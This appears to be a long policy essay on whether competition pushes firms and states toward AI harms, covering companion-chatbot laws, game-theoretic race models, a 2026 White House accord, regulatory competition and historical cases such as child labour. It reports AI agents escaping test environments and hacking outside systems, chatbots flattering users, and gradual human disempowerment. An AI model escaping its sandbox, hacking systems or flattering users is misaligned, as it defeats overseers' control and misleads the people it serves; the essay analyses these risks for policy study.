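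The lawsuits show that liability can change a company's conduct, contrary to the most pessimistic version of P4. But the restriction on minors came about a year after Garcia sued, and longer after her son died. Liability also deters a company less if it can go bankrupt, because it can't pay out more than it has. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy, since the company had also given up many of its younger users' conversations and faced larger rivals. Families could sue because they could point to a particular death, and a user who gradually stops calling friends would have a much weaker case.

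### Can users look after themselves?

The main objection to this part of the race argument is that nobody has to use a particular chatbot. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using Character.AI. However, those who had used it most intensively at the start were the most likely to stay, so leaving seems easiest for the people at least risk.

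Parents can also choose products with guardrails. The parents' experiment included only an unrestricted subscription, so it does not show what they would pay for a chatbot with guardrails like the one at the Turkish school. Such a chatbot might let a child keep up without learning less, but a teenager can usually open another chatbot in a new tab.

Trust might also be a selling point. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. The other 45.4% are a large enough group for a company to serve. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

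But users are poor judges of whether a chatbot is flattering them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. A company that trained its chatbot to be candid might therefore lose users to a rival that merely seemed candid. The graduate choosing between two law firms that both promise excellent training has a similar problem. An independent flattery score for each model would make honest chatbots easier to sell, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require flattery tests before release.

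User choice is therefore likely to protect people from some harms better than others. Users noticed GPT-4o's extravagant praise at once. They are less likely to notice, for example, that they have stopped asking a brother for recipes, and a more honest chatbot would not change that.

### Rules for companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they are not talking to a person. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. The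 law lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Both laws set common rules for companies, but there is little evidence on their effects. California does not require companies to start reporting how they handle suicidal thoughts until July 2027, and those reports will not show how many users would have come to harm without the law.

Existing experiments give some reason to doubt the reminders. Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgement of a quarrel just as much. Knowing that a chatbot is not human therefore seems to offer little protection against its advice. It might still help a child who has started to believe a character is real, but the experiment did not test this.

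Reminders every three hours also miss most use. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. Companion users often talk for longer, but someone could spend two hours with a character every evening and never see a reminder after the first. The procedures for suicidal thoughts are more promising, because they apply to conversations of any length and address the harm that led to the lawsuits.

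Neither law limits flattery or protects time with other people. A rule against flattery would be hard to write because a regulator would have to decide how much agreement is too much. When Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies for their experiments, readers often took the replies as approval.

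## AI developers racing to be first

If the first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will dominate the market, AI developers may be in a race in which a slight lead can win nearly everything. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. In ordinary competition, a slightly better chatbot usually wins only slightly more subscribers.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two developers choose each round between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5, and earn at most 2.4. After about nine rounds, whoever is ahead wins 100, or each wins 50 if they are level. Suppose one developer takes a single unsafe step and both otherwise play safe. That developer finishes half a step ahead and wins all 100, unless the unsafe step makes it lose everything. In the riskiest version of the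 game, the chance of that loss is 10%, but the unsafe step still raises the developer's average prize from 50 to about 90.

### Why rivals and information can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

- **Capability, c**, is a team's skill at building AI. It falls at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
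- **Safety, s**, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk).
- **Enmity, e**, is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 it does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins the race, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

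Suppose there are five teams, e is 1, μ is 2, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all choose the same level of safety, s, each has a one-in-five chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises that chance by 0.005, which adds 0.005s to its expected payoff. But the cut also makes disaster 0.01 more likely in the one case in five where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.002. A team gains from cutting safety as long as s is above 0.4, so the teams settle at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With n teams, the formula is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

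The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, with μ still at 2.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because teams learn how close the race is. Suppose everyone knows that the two best teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.3. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.2, so that the runner-up could catch up only by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If the leader were ahead by 1 or more, the chance would be zero.

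Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In this model, a team with no rivals would choose full safety, so competition causes all the risk. This follows from the assumption that the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down.

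### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

In a hypothetical example, three firms each have a business worth 100, and whoever builds AGI first gains another 60. If two of them race, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that destroys all three businesses. If all three race, the chance is 33%. When the other two race, a firm that stays out has a 70% chance of keeping its 100, which is worth 70. Joining adds a one-in-three chance of the prize, worth 20, but lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 67%, so the firm's position is worth 67% of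 120, or about 80. It therefore joins, although each firm would have 100 if nobody raced.

Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that AI firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on the technology that might cause it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls these conditions the "suicide region".

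### When rivals hold back

Fear of disaster can also make competitors slow down without any agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate that is slower than a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

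Suppose two firms' profits would grow by 4% a year if both raced and by 2% if both kept pace with safety research. If racing brings a constant risk of disaster, it is worth more to the firms than pacing only when that risk is below 2% a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only lasting outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, as in a stag hunt. Patience and faster safety research both favour pacing. These results are based only on the firms' own profits, and firms that also cared about harm to the public would find it easier to hold back.

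Real people may respond less to the size of the risk. Pham and colleagues describe an experiment by Domingos and Han in which people played the two-player race. Raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to their choices. Unsafe choices were more closely linked to the opponent's previous move and to whether the player was ahead or behind, though that analysis was exploratory.

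The models lead to different conclusions about the effects of information. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so it can use information to cut corners but not to respond to a rival that cuts them. Real developers can respond, as in the repeated games described earlier, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide, except perhaps in the last stretch of a race, when little time is left to retaliate.

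### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes three reasons why developers move fast. They prefer profits sooner, they bear only part of the danger that their speed adds, and arriving earlier improves their odds of winning the prize. Arriving first does not guarantee the prize. In Gan's main example, a developer with a one-year lead over two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55% chance of winning it.

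The example starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the danger it creates, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
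| The prize does not reward speed, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule serves the developers' joint interest | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the reward for speed achieves 91% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. But if developers already counted all the danger they created, removing the reward would account for only 39% of that reduction. The reward and developers' failure to count all the danger magnify each other's effects, so no single percentage describes the reward's share. Gan's average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

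The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half their computing power on research. These figures therefore do not measure real developers' motives. The exercise does show that impatience and shared danger alone could not explain such a fast race.

Gan is also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one developer can achieve alone. They expect a firm's credible commitment to caution to slow its rivals too. In Gan's example, if one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. If the prize were smaller, rivals might even respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

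### Developers who say they cannot slow down alone

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can control. It says companies are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

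The statement's signatories want the ability to slow down, but they are not calling for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought planning would be better than panicking in a crisis. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing.

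This is P3 as stated by people who work under the pressure it describes, but it also gives them an excuse not to slow down. OpenAI's conduct suggests that a developer can halt some work on its own despite this pressure. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It still released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, and we can infer little from the partial pause about whether a developer could sustain a long one.

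### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
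2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the result.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law.

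The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. Audits might still lead companies to put more effort into safety. If every developer in Gan's example had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The drop would be limited because developers would also race faster, raising capability research from 50% of their computing power to 75%. With a common rule on capability research as well, the chance would be 4%. The model does not cover how well audits catch problems, and catching them may be the accord's main value.

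The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Zachary Basu (2026) writes that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the accord's internal team would not have been enough, because people inside the company were already giving warnings. An outside auditor who reported to the board might have had more effect.

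### Self-interest and competition law

Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz as critics who warn that established companies want regulation because it would protect them from newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in UChicago News that firms may support common rules for a different self-interested reason, which is that the rules would relieve them of the pressure to cut safety to keep up with competitors.

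One company could have both motives, and in most of these models keeping newcomers out would itself reduce the danger. A rule's design is therefore more informative than its supporters' motives. A cap on the computing power that any company may use for research would constrain the largest developers first, while an expensive licence would mostly hurt small developers and could let their larger rivals charge customers more.

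Competition law is an obstacle even for companies that want to slow down together. When rivals agree to delay better products, their customers lose out, and the law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Gan notes that American officials assess qualifying research ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, warns that even the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on the pace of research would probably be harder to defend than one on audits. A limit set by law would avoid this problem, since companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. It would still need inspectors, because a developer that secretly broke it would get ahead.

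The two law firms could face the same difficulty if they agreed to have associates draft by hand. Their clients would immediately pay more and wait longer, and the firms would have to show that having better lawyers in ten years was worth it.

### Does the model carry over to human capacities?

A catastrophe would ruin the competing developers along with everyone else. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues, in their model of an AI race, assume a disaster affects all firms equally. In the model from *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers who cut corners. Neither assumption fits the case of a pupil who stops learning algebra because a chatbot does the homework, since the chatbot's developer keeps most or all of its profit.

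Suppose the harm in the worked example takes away only part of the winner's prize, with e still at 1 and μ still at 2. Five teams would then take no precautions unless the harm took away more than about 71% of the prize. With two teams, the threshold is 50%. A single developer would take full precautions even if it stood to lose only 1%, because it has no competitors. Competition can therefore make the most difference when a harm costs developers a little money, for example because users eventually notice that they are learning less and cancel.

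The example probably exaggerates how careful a monopolist would be. Protecting users' capacities can slow a developer down and also reduce its revenue, because many people prefer a chatbot that flatters them or gives them the answer.

Developers' support for pacing is weak evidence that they would accept rules to protect users' skills. They share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but where only users lose, developers may all gain from exploiting them. A slower race would not necessarily reduce people's reliance on AI either. In Gan's model, the computing power that developers stop using for research goes to serving customers, so people could use existing AI more. Pacing would still give schools and employers more time to adapt, and long studies of AI's effects would be less out of date when they finished.

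None of the accord's four layers mentions users' thinking skills, relationships or dependence on chatbots. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack other systems. The wording is "areas like cybersecurity", so a company could choose to monitor effects on users too, but the quoted text does not call for this. *Pacing the Frontier* does not mention these effects either.

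One explanation is that companies agree most readily on harms that could also hurt them. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Another explanation is that a hacked computer is easier to detect than a gradual loss of skill. But an auditor could already test models for flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update, so measurement is not always the obstacle.

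## Competition between states over regulation and education

A law can bind every AI developer or law firm in a country at once, but governments also compete with one another. In the state version of the race argument, governments weaken protective rules to attract or keep AI companies, and they bring AI into schools and offices too quickly because they fear falling behind other countries. P3 then becomes the claim that a country that holds back alone loses investment, income or military strength.

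### Do strict rules drive companies away?

Economists have long tested a similar claim about pollution. If factories move to countries with lax rules, known as pollution havens, governments have a reason to relax their own. Early studies found little sign of such moves, and later ones found a modest effect. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor examined US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where the cost of controlling pollution had risen most, but in the average industry this effect amounted to only about a tenth of the growth in trade.

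*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), by Ederington, Levinson and Minier, helps explain why the effect is small. Pollution control is a minor cost in most industries, and the industries that spend most on it are the hardest to move. AI developers may be easier to move than cement works, although their data centres need land and a lot of electricity.

A race to the bottom also requires governments to relax their rules in response to competition. Konisky (2007) found that American states adjusted their enforcement of environmental law to match the states they competed with for investment. But a race to the bottom would predict that states respond only when a competitor becomes laxer, and they also responded when one became stricter.

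Strict rules can even spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's limits on car exhaust. California was too large a market for carmakers to abandon, and once they had built cleaner cars for it, they had less reason to resist similar limits elsewhere. German carmakers that already met American limits, for example, stood to gain from stricter European standards.

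California's limits applied to every car sold in the state, so carmakers could not escape them by building their cars elsewhere. Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving therefore depends largely on whether the rule covers what the company sells or how it operates.

| Rule | How a company could escape it |
|---|---|
| Chatbots sold to pupils must give hints before answers | Stop selling to pupils in that country |
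| Trainee lawyers must draft a hundred contracts by hand | Send the work to lawyers abroad |
| Developers must have their models audited during training | Train the models abroad, unless the rule covers every model sold in the country |
| Schools must hold exams without AI | It can't, because the rule binds schools |

The pressure described in the first step of the argument therefore threatens the training of beginners at work more than the protection of pupils and other users. A company can still punish a country by withholding its products. Apple did this in 2024, when it delayed several AI features in the European Union and blamed the EU's competition rules.

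Governments compete for technology companies. Harvard Law School's *Move fast break things* (2026) describes how American states once offered tax breaks, subsidies and deregulation, each hoping to become the next Silicon Valley. Of these, only deregulation weakens people's protection. A government can use tax breaks and subsidies to attract data centres and still regulate chatbots.

### Europe postpones its AI rules

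The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its obligations due to start in stages. The strictest obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In July 2026, nine days before most of these rules were due to start, the EU published a regulation that postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

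Competition was part of the reason the EU delayed its rules on high-risk AI. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* says the stated goal was to make Europe more competitive while protecting its citizens. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports of lobbying by large American and European technology companies and of concerns raised by Washington. But Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, denied that the EU was backing down and said companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. The IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich said in The Decoder that the original deadline had been practically impossible to meet.

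If Heidrich is right, the EU would have needed some delay even without foreign rivals. The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which is hard to explain as a race to the bottom. Raposo (2026), who argues that the Act overregulates, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. The episode is therefore evidence that competitive worries can delay a rule, but only weak evidence that they can remove one.

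The delay also has little to do with lost skills. In education, the high-risk rules cover systems that admit pupils, mark their work or watch for cheating. An ordinary chatbot that does a pupil's homework is outside that category, so the delay mainly postpones protection against unfair decisions.

### Washington against the American states

In the United States, politicians and companies have used competition with China to argue for overriding state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China" (Arbel and Tokson 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) wrote that by June 2026 the federal government had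 resisted the states' initiatives and left the matter to Congress.

This dispute counts against the idea that the states themselves are in a race to the bottom. If they were, nobody in Washington would need to stop them from regulating. California has more leading AI developers to lose than any other state, yet it passed the law on companion chatbots described earlier and another that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

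Lobbying about China may have weakened California's rules. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before companies released powerful models. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons, including that it covered only the largest models.

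Opponents of state laws also have an argument that does not depend on China. Fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for a small company. But that is a reason for one national rule. A moratorium with nothing to replace the state laws would spare companies the differing rules but leave users without the protection a national rule could provide.

### Australia acts alone, and Britain looks for company

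Australia has shown that a medium-sized country can regulate large foreign companies by itself. In December 2025 it began requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The platforms stayed in the country, and in January 2026 the government announced that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

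Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for age limits before Australia's took effect. In early 2026, France's lower house voted for a minimum age of 15 and Spain's prime minister proposed one of 16. This spread resembles the California effect, though governments may be copying a popular policy rather than responding to what companies have already built. It also doesn't show that age limits work. The 4.7 million is a count of accounts, not children, and some teenagers will have opened new accounts with a false age.

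Australia had relatively little to lose by acting alone because none of the big platforms are based there. Most countries likewise have no big AI developers, so the first step of the argument applies mainly to the United States, China and a few others. Smaller countries face a different risk, retaliation from a more powerful state. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A government that gives in to such a threat is not competing for investment, and an agreement among small countries would help only if they could resist together.

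In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill.

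Waiting for the compact makes sense for rules on AI systems that developers might lose control of, because one country's rules can't protect it from a system built elsewhere. But Britain can enforce its own rules on what British children may use, as Australia does, so it has less reason to delay those. The compact may also end up with little force. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle". If that happened, Britain would have delayed its own law for little benefit.

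### Do governments rush AI into schools?

The fear behind the second step is common in American politics. Arbel and Tokson quote the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer warning that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". In April 2025 Trump signed an order on AI education whose stated aim was to keep the United States a global leader. That year's American AI Action Plan called for faster adoption of AI across government, especially in the Department of Defense.

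Letting AI do pupils' exercises is a clear threat to their skills in a way that teaching them how AI works is not. Governments can also scale back AI in schools without waiting for other countries to do the same, as South Korea did. It introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, but in August, after objections from teachers and parents, its parliament stripped them of their status as official textbooks.

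A government also has a stronger reason than a law firm to protect skills, because most people spend their lives in the country where they went to school, while a trained associate can leave for a rival firm. If pupils learn less, their country later has less productive workers and lower tax revenue. P2 is therefore weaker for states than for firms, except in countries that many educated people leave.

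Ministers may still ignore the loss, because better teaching takes perhaps 15 years to raise tax revenue and they may face an election in four. A minister who discounted the future at 20% a year would count only about 6% of a benefit 15 years away, compared with 64% at a rate of 3%. But a short planning horizon would do the same damage in a country with no foreign rivals.

### When rivalry paid for schools

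Rivalry between states has often led them to spend more on their people. France lost a war to Prussia in 1871, and many French people gave Prussian schoolteachers some of the credit. France made primary schooling free in 1881 and compulsory in 1882.

Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues (2019), in *Education and military rivalry*, tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used data on European countries over 150 years and on a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Countries under military threat invested more in education, and the response was stronger in democracies. The pattern remained when they looked at rivalries in a country's immediate neighbourhood, which are less likely to result from its own policies.

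This is the strongest evidence against the second step, because it covers many countries over a long period and shows the opposite of the relationship that step predicts. However, countries under threat may have changed in other ways that also encouraged schooling, and primary school enrolment doesn't measure good judgement. Governments facing rivals may want literate soldiers but not independent citizens. In *Raised to Obey* (2024), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that many governments expanded schooling to teach obedience after unrest at home.

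The United States provides a more recent example. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Eleven months later Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which gave federal money to student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. In the Act, Congress declared that national security required "the fullest development of the mental resources and technical skills" of young people.

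Sputnik was only one cause of the 1958 education law. Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying for years to pass such a law against opponents who objected to federal control of schools, and fear of a rival helped them succeed. The same kind of fear can lead to more training or to weaker rules, depending on who makes use of it and on what the government believes will win the contest. In 1958 the government believed that trained people would, so the precedent may not hold if governments now believe that computing power will.

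### If governments no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop this possibility into a general argument. They give two reasons why economies and governments roughly serve people's interests: people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and they cannot function without people's work and thought. If AI makes that work and thought unnecessary, they argue, people's ability to steer will weaken too. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens were represented.

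Some invented figures illustrate the effect on schooling. Suppose it costs a government £100,000 to educate a child, and this raises the child's lifetime earnings by £400,000. If the government taxes the increase at 35%, it collects £140,000, which is more than the schooling cost. Now suppose AI cuts the increase in earnings to £200,000. The government collects only £70,000, so it loses £30,000 on each child. The schooling is still worth twice what it costs, but most of the benefit goes to the child. A government that cared only about revenue would stop funding it, while one that answered to parents would probably continue.

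Spending on skills could fall before AI takes over the work, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and individuals put less into a skill because they expect AI to have it soon, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) extends the worry to public education. Once production and military power no longer depend on population size, elites would have a reason to undo reforms like free schooling. Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic.

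Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments can raise money without relying on a skilled population. Gylfason (2001) found that countries more dependent on natural resources had lower school enrolment, while Stijns (2006), who measured resource wealth differently, found that richer endowments went with more schooling. Kuwait charges its citizens no income tax and still gives them free education, but its pupils score poorly in international tests for such a rich country. Oil revenue does not necessarily make a government abandon schools, but it may make it less concerned about whether pupils learn. The comparison also understates the risk from AI, since even an oil state needs teachers, doctors and soldiers.

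Competition matters less to this argument than it first appears. Kulveit and colleagues expect that anyone who resists replacing people with AI "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". This competitive pressure (P3) affects how fast the change happens. But a single world government that lived on AI profits would have just as little financial reason to educate anyone. Under the monopoly test, a rule binding all states might therefore slow the loss of citizens' bargaining power without restoring it.

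### Would voters and owners keep control?

The most natural objection is that people can have power without being productive. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. People also own AI systems and the companies that run them, and can direct both. As long as people keep their votes and property rights, a country made rich by AI could spend more on schools than it does today.

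Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay wealthy through ownership or redistribution, but they argue that the different sources of power are connected. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion, and workers who are no longer needed can't go on strike. Pensioners have kept their incomes without working, but only in economies that still needed other people to work.

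Votes are probably a better safeguard than share ownership. Owners have a reason to educate their own children, but not necessarily anyone else's, and shares are far less evenly spread than votes. Taking the vote away from people who already have it is also much harder than never granting it. But votes protect only what voters ask for. Aghion and colleagues found that democratic institutions by themselves were associated with less investment in education, and parents who want their own child to keep up with classmates may not vote for schools to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues show that governments could lose an important reason to invest in people, but not that the remaining reasons would be too weak.

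### Talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual AI race from the risks of talking as if there were one. They warned that the talk alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing America to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

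Some of those actors gained from the story. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense. China's main plan for AI concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer reports these details, but it bases much of its article on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent sources.

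The story of a race can be true even if companies profit from it. Ferguson, who accepts the word "race", describes the contest between the two superpowers as real and barely controlled. Chinese companies can be strong competitors even if their government is not pursuing superintelligence. The critics have shown that American officials often assumed they knew China's aims, and that this assumption suited companies that wanted contracts or lighter rules.

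The assumption could also be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson compare it to a "security dilemma", in which each state takes the other's defensive preparations as a threat and responds with its own. As in the law firms' stag hunt, restraint may then be worthwhile only if the other side is more likely than not to show it. If speeches about a race lower Washington's estimate of the chance of Chinese restraint from 60% to 40%, Washington's best choice switches from restraint to racing, even though nothing in China has changed. Hostility may also matter. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a trailing state takes risks with a dangerous technology to gain an advantage only if it is fairly close to the leader and the two sides are highly adversarial.

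Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the contest has a finish line. Knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. If there is no finish line, the United States and China are in a repeated game with no known last round, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. The argument is weakest if AI can speed up its own development, because a country with a small lead might then advance faster than its rivals could copy it.

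Neither possibility gives the United States much reason to leave children unprotected. Since 2021 China has limited under-18s to about three hours of online gaming in an ordinary week, and in December 2025 its internet regulator proposed requiring humanlike chatbots to remind users to take a break after two hours. American companies that oppose similar rules because of China are objecting to limits that their Chinese competitors may also face at home.

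## Child labour, white phosphorus, leaded petrol and cigarette advertising

Long before AI, firms competed in ways that harmed people, and governments eventually regulated some of that competition. Child labour, white phosphorus matches, leaded petrol and cigarette advertising each test a different part of the race argument. For each, it helps to ask who competed, who was harmed, whether a monopolist would have done the same, what ended the harm and how long that took.

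### Children in British mills

In the early nineteenth century, British cotton mills competed with one another and with mills abroad, and many of their workers were children. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, many owners claimed they needed children to keep their products competitive. The children bore the harm, including lost schooling and damaged health.

Parliament limited this work in stages:

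- **1833.** Most textile mills could no longer employ children under 9. Children aged 9 to 12 could work at most 9 hours a day, and those aged 13 to 17 at most 12. Four inspectors enforced the rules.
- **1844.** Children could now start at 8, but until they turned 13 they could work only about half the day and had to attend school. Women came under the same 12-hour limit as teenagers.
- **1847.** The limit for women and teenagers fell to 10 hours.

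Opponents warned that Britain would lose its industry to countries without such limits. In an 1836 parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, one speaker predicted that capital would move abroad and that Saxony, Switzerland and the United States would undersell England. That did not happen, and Marx's *Capital Volume One* describes 1859 and 1860, more than a decade after the ten-hour law, as the peak years of the English cotton industry. The limits may have hurt the mills, but they did not ruin them.

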